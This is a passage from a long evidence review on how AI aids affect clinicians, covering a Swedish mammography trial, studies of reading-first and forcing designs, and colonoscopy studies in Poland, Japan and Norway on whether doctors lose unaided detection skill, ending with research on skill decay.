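The strongest evidence of net benefit in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final outcomes. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

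That is a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20%, so it passed. The confidence interval is too wide to show that AI reduces interval cancers, and the lead researcher acknowledged in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to test this. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89. Earlier results had shown 29% more cancers detected and 44% less screen reading for radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

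These are good results for patients, but they don't measure the radiologists' own skill. The AI group's sensitivity depends on the software's risk scores, the choice between one reader and two, the marks, and the radiologists' judgement. If the radiologists had become worse at reading alone, the software could have made up for it without any change in the outcome.

The comparison with the control group also cannot show whether radiologists lost skill, because the trial randomised women, not radiologists. If the same radiologists read for both groups, any loss of skill would have lowered sensitivity in the control group too, making AI look better.

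### Who reads first

An aid can help overall and still cause avoidable misses, so designers have looked for ways to reduce those misses without losing the benefit. An obvious way is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of reading first with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI displayed its confidence in each finding, with a red triangle if it was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording their own answers, which they could then revise.

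When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output at once agreed with it in 71% of their answers, compared with 65% for those who made their own reading first. The gap came mostly from less serious findings. For conditions that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%, so radiologists seem to have relied less on the flag when the condition was urgent.

The researchers also used the 60% cut-off to estimate the effect of the triangle itself, since findings just above and just below the cut-off had almost the same AI score. Radiologists who saw the output at once were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the cut-off than one just below it. For those who read first, the difference was 11 points, but they had settled nearly all their answers before seeing any triangles, so most of those 11 points must reflect differences in the findings. The triangle's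 own effect was therefore probably closer to 13 points (24 minus 11).

People who read the images before seeing the AI's output were misled less often by its mistakes, but they also benefited less when it was right. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, they were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong and 94% accurate when it was right, compared with 62% and 96% for people who saw the output immediately. Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 90% with reading first and 91% with immediate output, though the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference.

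The radiologists who read first hardly ever changed their answers, so their final answers were in effect unaided readings. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI.

Those who read first should probably have revised more. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and because every answer was a yes or a no, exactly one side was right in each disagreement. Measured against the majority verdict of ten or more radiologists, the AI was 94% accurate, four points better than these readers, so it must have been right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements.

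Fogliato and colleagues offer possible reasons for this reluctance to revise. Reopening a finished case takes effort, and people tend to look for evidence that supports a decision they have already made. The radiologists who read first also rated the AI as less useful, perhaps because they used it so little.

The students in Kunar's study had the same problem to a lesser degree. They missed 11% of correctly marked cancers when the marks appeared after their own search, compared with 6% when the marks were there from the start. They still missed fewer cancers overall.

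Doctors can be more willing to revise their readings than the veterinary radiologists were. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, a study of chest X-rays, readers accepted the software's detection of 78 of the 117 lesions they had initially missed. They accepted its detections less often for obscure lesions (55%) than for distinct ones (74%). In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) found that software helped radiologists make fewer errors on mammograms, even though they ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts.

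**The better the machine, the more people lose by refusing to revise their answers.** Reading first preserves an independent opinion and loses little when the machine and the reader are about equally good. But a reader who never changes an answer loses most of the benefit of a machine that is clearly better. The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe made a similar point in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* about the eye-tracking experiment with 12 breast-screening radiologists. He noted that the AI alone did better than the radiologists did with it, so they could have trusted it more.

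### Asking for the machine's opinion

Another design shows the machine's output only when the reader asks for it. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013), by Hupse and colleagues, compared this design with automatic marks. The researchers scored readers on whether they detected a mass and located it correctly. The average score was 0.57 unaided and 0.62 when readers could request the software's opinion. Automatic marks on the same kind of images made no difference.

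Automatic marks are meant to stop readers from overlooking abnormalities. But readers often look at an abnormality and then dismiss it. An opinion on request can help in these cases, because the reader has already found the spot and wants help interpreting it.

The weakness of giving machine help only on request is that people don't always ask. A reader who has overlooked a cancer has no spot to ask about. In Kunar's study, students who could choose whether to ask seldom did, and they missed more cancers than students who had to see the machine's marks after their first search.

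### Making people think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual judgement. Hospitals have used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted the idea to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

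Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used a "forcing" design, which made them click a button to see these, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient 49% of the time working alone, 27% with a forcing design, and 8% with immediate suggestions and explanations. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors. They did not lower performance across all the questions, which was 57% with them and 56% with immediate suggestions.

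The researchers found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded first answer to a simple delay. It also lasted only about 15 minutes and did not involve experts. A radiologist who has to repeat the same extra step thousands of times might soon do it without thinking.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but said they would like to use them nearly as much as immediate suggestions (an average of 3.62 out of 5, against 3.78). The evidence for a trade-off is mainly that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That may just mean that people who trust a system follow it more.

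When the AI was wrong, forcing helped everyone spot the right ingredient. But only people who said they enjoy mental effort got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best substitute. In a clinic, such a design may be least helpful to staff who don't enjoy mental effort, and they may be the ones who need it most.

### Explanations

In the experiment with meals, participants who saw the AI's explanations immediately did far worse on the cases it got wrong than people who had no AI. This suggests that giving reasons for a machine's answers may not help people catch its errors, although many designers hope it will. Explanations that people don't read closely may simply make the machine look competent.

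*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points. Explanations did not reverse this loss. Heatmaps can also highlight the wrong area. The review cites a test on chest X-rays in which some heatmap methods scored only 0.024 to 0.16 out of 1 for locating the diseased area.

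The main evidence on the other side is the breast-imaging study in which heatmaps halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice. Less experienced readers benefited more, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Perhaps a heatmap helps when it highlights the wrong thing. If the AI reports cancer and the map highlights ordinary tissue, the reader can see that something is wrong. A heatmap would help much less if it highlighted a plausible-looking shadow, and it can do little when the AI misses a cancer.

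RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists showing the machine's confidence among possible safeguards. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain did not significantly improve on the plain explanation. In the mammogram with three false marks, low scores may have helped readers to clear a healthy woman, but a low score on a real cancer could falsely reassure them.

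| Design | Tested by | Accuracy | Time | Users' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent reading | Fogliato and colleagues | 91%; better when the AI was right, worse when it was wrong | About 190 seconds a case | Rated the AI more useful |
| Unaided-first reading | Fogliato and colleagues | 90%; the reverse pattern | About 190 seconds a case | Rated the AI less useful and rarely revised |
| Unaided-first reading | Kunar | Fewer misses than with immediate marks or marks on request | No figure | No figure |
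| Output on request | *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* | Better than unaided reading; automatic marks were not | No figure | No figure |
| Forced reflection | Buçinca and colleagues | Same overall as immediate suggestions; better when the AI was wrong | A 30-second wait in one version | Found it more complex |
| Immediate explanations | Buçinca and colleagues | Better overall than no AI; much worse when the AI was wrong | No added wait | Found it less complex |

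### Where reading first breaks down

Telling people to read first is not enough. In the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before consulting the program's marks, yet they found only 21% of the cancers the program had not marked. They did not have to write down an answer before looking at the marks, so they were not committed to a first impression. This is a good argument for software that hides its output until the reader has entered a judgement. Recording that judgement would also show how often readers change a correct answer to a wrong one.

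Readers who must record an answer first can still put less effort into it if they know that help is coming. Du-Crow and colleagues found that non-experts searched less of the image when marks would follow, although they did not detect measurably fewer targets. A hurried reader might even enter "normal" as a placeholder to see the machine's output sooner.

Time pressure makes this more likely, but the experiments provide little evidence about its effect. The veterinary radiologists took about three minutes over each X-ray whether or not they read first, and they could take breaks. Readers in the English breast-screening programme spend about a minute on each case. Entering a separate first answer for every woman could make a list of 200 take noticeably longer, especially if the reader must then review each disagreement. Cases with more marks also take longer. AuntMinnie reports that the readers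 tested by Taib and colleagues took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

A short delay may suit screening better than a compulsory first answer. If the machine's marks appeared 30 seconds after the images, a reader who spends a minute on each case could search unaided for half that time and finish no later than usual. But a fast reader might finish before the marks appeared, and there would be no record of what readers thought before seeing them.

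Neither approach works well for live video such as colonoscopy. An endoscopist cannot stop to record an opinion on every stretch of bowel, and delayed boxes could appear after the polyp has left the screen.

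## Whether doctors find fewer polyps unaided after using AI

Most experiments on automation bias measure what people do while a machine is helping them. In colonoscopy, three research groups have measured how doctors perform without AI after working with it. One found a sharp drop in unaided detection, and the other two found no drop.

### The drop in four Polish centres

Budzyń and colleagues reported the drop in unaided polyp detection in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four Polish centres had started using a commercial computer-aided detection (CADe) system at the end of 2021 as part of a larger randomised trial. From then on, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI.

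The main analysis included only diagnostic colonoscopies performed without AI. The researchers compared those from roughly three months before the AI system arrived with those from roughly three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

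Before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, a detection rate of 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

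Although the study sits inside a randomised trial, the drop comes from a non-randomised comparison. The trial assigned patients to AI or no AI by date, and only after the system had arrived. It could not randomise patients between autumn and winter, so anything else that changed in those months might have caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that it is unclear whether the trial randomised all of the later unaided patients.

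### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year. The four centres gave the freed appointments to diagnostic patients from the waiting list. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a heavier workload might have left doctors hurried or tired. That is possible, but the extra diagnostic examinations replaced screening examinations that the study didn't count, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than these figures indicate.

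Differences between the patients in the two periods are a bigger concern. People who have been on a waiting list may be less urgent cases, with fewer adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the ADR, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Adjusting for patients' characteristics barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69, and the ADR fell for every recorded reason for examination. But the researchers adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60, and they did not know why more than a third of patients were examined. Differences they did not measure might still explain the drop.

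On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). This is higher than their rate without AI in the same months, 22.4%. It is lower than their rate before they had AI, 28.4%, but chance could explain that difference.

The results from AI days fit two other explanations better than a simple loss of the ability to recognise polyps. Healthier patients would lower the ADR on days with and without AI. Less careful steering of the camera would too, since software cannot mark a polyp that never comes into view. If doctors had only become worse at noticing polyps on the screen, the AI's boxes should have made up for much of the loss.

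The size of the drop also varied widely between centres. The centre with the highest initial ADR fell from 39.7% to 27.6% and the next highest from 29.4% to 21.0%, while the other two fell by less than four points each. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may have contributed, because an unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more typical one. This could explain why the centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, but not why the ADR fell across all four centres combined, unless their combined initial rate was also unusually high. Without the centre that fell most, the ADR still fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, although chance could produce a difference of that size in the smaller sample.

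Five of the 19 doctors, all women, account for much of the drop in ADR. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period, about 26 of them patients of the five women. Something particular to a handful of doctors, such as a change in the patients they saw, could therefore have moved the overall figure. The difference between the groups is poor evidence that AI affects women more.

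### Why ADR cannot separate ability from effort

An adenoma counts towards a doctor's ADR only if the doctor brings it into view, notices it, recognises it as worth removing, and sends it to a pathologist, who confirms that it is an adenoma.

Different causes could produce the Polish drop, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 40% of patients have one adenoma each and that a doctor finds 71% of them. The ADR is 0.40 × 0.71, or 28.4%. It falls to 22.4% if the doctor starts to find only 56% of the adenomas, or if the doctor still finds 71% but only 31.5% of patients have an adenoma.

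The doctor's 71% is itself a product of two things. A doctor who brings 89% of adenomas into view and recognises 80% of those will find about 71%. If recognition slips to 63%, the doctor finds 56%. The result is the same if recognition stays at 80% but the doctor washes and inspects the bowel less carefully and brings only 70% of adenomas into view. In the first case the doctor may have lost some ability, and in the second they have put in less effort. **The same fall in ADR can come from a doctor who sees less well or from one who looks less hard.**

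Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out. Shorter withdrawals would have suggested less effort. The researchers also did not report how often doctors removed tissue that turned out to be harmless, a rough substitute for the false-alarm rate that colonoscopy lacks. If doctors had removed less harmless tissue as well as fewer adenomas, they might simply have adopted a stricter response criterion.

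Critics have looked for an answer in the study's other outcomes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the published objections, including one that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced adenomas did not significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. (Advanced adenomas are those that are large or closer to becoming cancer.)

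The first half of this objection is weak. Adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, and the adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell by a similar proportion, about a fifth. The fall in adenomas per colonoscopy just missed statistical significance because the count varies so much from patient to patient.

The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before AI was introduced to 0.063 after. But these growths are rare, with about 49 in the first period and 41 in the second, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half. They are also usually the easiest to see, so an inattentive doctor would probably miss other polyps first. If anything, the stable rate is evidence against the later patients being healthier, since healthier patients should have had fewer advanced adenomas too. Cancers did not become rarer either, with six in the first period and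 eight in the second.

Another figure is some evidence against a loss of skill. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors working without AI found an average of 1.91 adenomas before they started using it and 1.92 after. If they had begun to overlook more adenomas of every kind, they should have found fewer in patients who had several. The average might not change, however, if the later patients were just less likely to have any adenomas. This figure is also imprecise, and the true average could have fallen by about a third of an adenoma per patient.

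The speed of the change makes a loss of ability less likely. On average, each doctor used AI in about 39 of the diagnostic examinations that the study counted, over about three months. The doctors also used AI in some examinations that the researchers did not count, but the total is still very small compared with decades of practice. Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill so quickly, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

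Budzyń and colleagues assume that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. Although their title uses the word "deskilling", this explanation describes a loss of effort, which a doctor could reverse the next day. They cite Troya and colleagues' finding that people's eyes travel less when boxes are on the screen, but those recordings don't show whether the same happens on a day without the boxes.

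In a letter to the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation" as another explanation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to the rest. An endoscopist might watch each frame less closely and spend more time exposing hidden areas of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues treat the Polish results as showing that this is already happening, but the study did not record where the doctors directed their attention. If the doctors had become better at exposing the bowel wall, they would probably also have found more polyps on AI days than they had found before, and they did not.

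Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, raised the opposite possibility, that the study underestimated the harm because its ADR left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also turn into cancer and are harder to see. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the drop could be larger for these lesions. They also called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said that the field now needs trials to determine whether the effect is real, which is much more cautious than most retellings of their result.

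### Three years of use in Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. But at least two other groups have measured unaided detection in doctors who use AI.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed CADe in half its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room, so the same doctors worked with and without AI throughout.

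The researchers excluded about 70% of the 18,962 patients, for reasons such as known polyps, previous surgery or an examination by a novice. They then matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, leaving 2,356 in each group. They divided the doctors into high detectors, whose ADR was at least 25% before the centre had AI, and low detectors.

The study tracked performance over time with a cumulative sum, a running tally that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when they don't. The steps are set so that the tally stays roughly level for a doctor who performs at the expected rate, and a lasting change in performance shows up as a slope. In examinations without AI, high detectors improved over the three years and low detectors showed no significant change.

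An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It mistakenly describes the Polish drop as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although the Polish study included only experienced ones. It also mentions two weaknesses of the Japanese study, that it covered one centre and that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

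Another weakness is that every doctor in the study had access to AI. Doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, and without a comparison group that never used AI, nobody can tell whether these doctors would have improved more without it. The matching doesn't solve this problem, because it only made patients in the AI rooms resemble those in the other rooms, and the patients of 2023 may still have differed from those of 2021.

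The British gastroenterologists Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also pointed out that doctors in the data detected larger adenomas, high-grade adenomas (those whose cells look closest to cancer) and invasive cancers at higher rates when they worked without AI. They suggested that the AI's boxes draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones.

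In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues reported that high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% without AI (79 adenomas) and 3.0% with it (72), while invasive cancers made up 1.8% (31 cancers) and 0.7% (16). But each group had 2,356 patients, and 79 divided by 2,356 is 3.4%, not 4.6%.

The percentages match the counts only if the researchers divided by the number of growths found, which would be about 1,700 without AI and 2,400 with it. Doctors found many more small growths with AI, so the serious ones made up a smaller share of the total even where their number hardly changed. As a share of patients, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common with and without AI, but cancers still differed by about two to one.

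Okumura and colleagues doubt that AI caused doctors to miss these cancers, which averaged 20.6 millimetres across. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways that the matching did not capture. This is plausible, because a two-centimetre growth is hard to overlook with or without AI. But if patients with more serious disease tended to be examined in the rooms without AI, the unaided ADR may also look better than it should. Their reply to the letter therefore makes the study's reassuring result a little less certain.

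### Before, during and after AI in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then with it removed altogether. Six of the doctors were experienced, having performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

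The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, instead of the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Norway's national registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a pathologist's report. The doctor estimates the polyp's size by eye, against an instrument of known width.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
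|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

While the AI was on, it helped the less experienced doctors but did not measurably help the experienced ones. Neither group's polyp detection changed significantly between the first and last phases.

The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% at the start to 36.3% at the end, mostly because their shares of the examinations changed, not because they kept part of their gain. Three of the seven, who had started with some of the lowest detection rates, performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. If each of the seven had repeated their first-phase rate in the last phase, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. This is why the odds ratio, which accounts for who performed each examination, is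 close to 1.

The odds ratio of 1.03 for that group could hide a small loss of skill, because it does not adjust for changes in the doctors' patients. Patients in the last phase had a median age of 61, compared with 56 in the first, and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps easier to find. In the same data, every five years of age raised the odds of finding one by about 18%.

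The result for experienced doctors is more reliable, since they performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase and their patients differed less between phases. But it doesn't rule out a meaningful loss. The lower end of the interval, 0.76, would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The researchers planned the study to have a good chance of detecting a five-point rise, so it was unlikely to show whether a loss of two or three points had occurred.

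Three experienced doctors found fewer polyps unaided after using AI, and three found more. One doctor's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the 27.7% comes from only 47 examinations. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had no lasting effect and the rates fluctuated by chance, but it would also fit AI having improved some doctors' skills and harmed others'.

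Another reason for caution is that the experienced doctors got no benefit from the AI. Some doctors disliked its sound signal, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced ones may have been reluctant to use the AI effectively. Doctors who paid little attention to the boxes had little chance to become dependent on them, so their steady performance afterwards is weak evidence about doctors who rely on AI.

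### Which explanations fit all three studies

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four Polish centres over six months | One Japanese centre over three years | Three Norwegian clinics over three and a half years |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | High and low detectors, no novices | Six experienced, seven less so |
| Unaided examinations | 795 before AI, 648 after its arrival | 2,356 while AI was in use | 1,753 before AI, 1,521 after its removal |
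| AI use at the time of the unaided test | On other days | In other rooms | None |
| Measure | ADR | Trend in ADR | Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided detection | Fell by six points | Did not decline | No significant change |

The Polish and Norwegian results differ, but both are compatible with a true drop in detection rate of perhaps three percentage points, which lies between the two studies' estimates. If AI had the same effect on experienced doctors in both countries, odds ratios as far apart as 0.69 and 0.93 would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, by a rough calculation.

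The studies also measured different things. Doctors in Poland did not find fewer advanced adenomas, so the drop in detection was probably mostly in small ones. Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so their figures would not show a drop limited to those. Such a drop would also matter less to patients, because very small polyps seldom become cancer.

Pedersen and colleagues prefer timing as the explanation. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The drop may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors' last phase came on average about four months after their AI phase, which would have given them time to return to their old habits. A brief dip in the first few weeks would hardly show in their average results.

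This would make the drop a temporary change in effort or habit, not deskilling. But the explanation fits poorly with the Japanese study. If switching makes doctors careless on days without AI, the doctors in that study should have become careless too, yet they alternated between AI and unaided work for three years without any decline. Their performance may have dropped at first and then recovered, or the centre's high standards may have protected them, but nobody has shown either.

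A lasting loss of perceptual ability is the least well-supported explanation. It would have had to occur within three months in doctors with decades of practice, yet it did not appear in Japan after three years or in Norway after the AI was removed. Such a loss remains possible in doctors who depend on AI more heavily or go much longer without unaided practice. The Polish and Japanese doctors all continued to do a large share of their examinations without AI, and a hospital with AI in every room would take away that practice.

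A change in the patients remains a serious possible explanation for the Polish result. It accounts for the low adenoma detection rate (ADR) on AI days and the steady number of adenomas in patients who had any, without assuming anything unusual about the doctors. The steady number of advanced adenomas is weak evidence against it. Less careful inspection also explains the low ADR on AI days, as well as why the doctors kept finding the most obvious growths. On present evidence, the two explanations are about equally plausible, and both may have contributed.

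### When AI adds nothing in routine practice

Budzyń and colleagues also concluded from their result that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Many of these trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. One pooled analysis of 44 trials, which Zhou cites, put the adenoma detection rate at 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. But if the doctors alternated between working with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did, using AI may have made their unaided work worse. The trials would then have compared AI with an unaided detection rate that AI had already lowered.

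A large American study tests this, because its comparison group worked in different hospitals. Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, randomly chose which veterans' hospitals would receive computer-aided detection devices first. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received them and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities still without them.

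The doctors at the second group of hospitals had no AI, so deskilling from its use cannot have lowered their results. The benefit of about five points is therefore probably real. It is smaller than the eight points in the pooled trials. Deskilling in those trials' comparison groups might explain some of the gap, but so might differences in doctors, patients and how often people used the devices.

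The study does not show how well the doctors with AI could find polyps without it. Dominitz and colleagues describe the effect on skill as undetermined, and they had no record of which examinations used AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that withdrawal times in the roughly 13,000 examinations with data did not change significantly after the devices arrived. This is weak evidence that doctors kept up their effort, though they could have looked less carefully in the same amount of time. A quarter of the 124 doctors who answered a survey worried about relying on the devices too much.

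Other studies in ordinary practice have found no clear benefit from AI. Zhou reports that in a three-month trial of a device at Stanford, the ADR was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without, and the unit then stopped using it. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference among 497 patients in Europe and Canada, although doctors found more sessile serrated lesions with AI.

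A German trial tested the EndoMind AI system on 928 adults at five outpatient practices, where every doctor had at least ten years' experience (Healio, 2023, reporting on the trial's first presentation). *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) reports that the trial found no significant difference in ADR or withdrawal time, but might have missed a smaller effect.

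The same pattern has appeared in patients at higher risk. In a trial of 733 people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that makes bowel cancer much more likely, the ADR was 34% with AI and 31% without. The difference was again not significant, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*. In another randomised trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, doctors at centres with high ADRs found more adenomas per patient with AI, and junior doctors benefited more, but most of the extra adenomas were tiny.

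These disappointing results bear on deskilling because a doctor's ADR can stay the same with AI for two reasons. The doctor may ignore the boxes and search exactly as before, or may rely on the boxes and search less, so that the polyps the software adds are offset by the ones the doctor no longer finds. Without the AI, a doctor who had ignored it would perform as before, but one who had relied on it would do worse, at least until they started searching properly again.

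Interviews suggest that many experienced doctors are of the first kind. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe. None relied on it alone to detect polyps. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every box, mid-career doctors treated it as a safety net, and most late-career doctors had stopped using it because the false alarms distracted them. This would explain why AI did so little for the experienced doctors in Germany and Norway. It would also mean that any loss of skill is most likely among newer doctors, who rely on the boxes more and were not included in the Polish study.

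But 13 interviews are a small sample for a claim about a profession, and doctors are poor judges of how thoroughly they search. Measuring the same doctors without AI would be better evidence, but that will soon be harder in the veterans' hospitals, a large health system. Based on their own results, they decided to buy the devices for every facility, which will leave no hospitals in the system without AI for comparison.

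## What long disuse does to pilots' and navigators' skills

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies still did much of their work without AI, so they kept practising. Airline pilots get less practice, because the autopilot does most of the flying and a long-haul pilot may land only two or three times a month. Many drivers have followed satellite navigation for years. If long disuse weakens people's unaided skills, pilots and these drivers are good groups to study.

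### How fast unused skills fade

In most research on skill decay, experimenters train people on a task, test them, wait, and test them again. They report the change as an effect size, d, which is the second average score minus the first, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. (This is not the d′ of signal detection theory.) A d of −1 means the average person performs about as well after the wait as someone at the 16th percentile did just after training.

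Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled results from 53 articles, mostly laboratory studies. The average change across all gaps was −0.95, which is large. The results for gaps of different lengths were less orderly than one might expect:

| Gap without practice | Data points | Change in performance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | About 0 |
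| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

People presumably don't forget more in two weeks than in two months. Each row comes from different studies with different tasks, and the figure for gaps of more than a year is based on three data points. The paper's summary gives that last figure as d = −1.4, which means the average person performed worse than about 92% of freshly trained people. The paper's discussion wrongly concludes that the average person was performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, but d doesn't measure what percentage of the skill is left.

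A much larger successor, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. At those rates, people lost half their gains from training after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

Those are averages over very different tasks. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind that work, found that accuracy fell by about 0.16 a month on laboratory tasks such as tracking a moving dot, but by only about 0.05 a month on real-world tasks such as surgical procedures. Accuracy in a real job therefore probably falls much more slowly than laboratory experiments suggest.

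### What slows the loss

Psychologists have long thought that retention depends most on how deeply a skill was first learned. Overlearning, which means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard, should therefore slow forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their data points included information on overlearning, and those covered a narrow range. An earlier meta-analysis that they cite, by Driskell and colleagues, found a moderate benefit.

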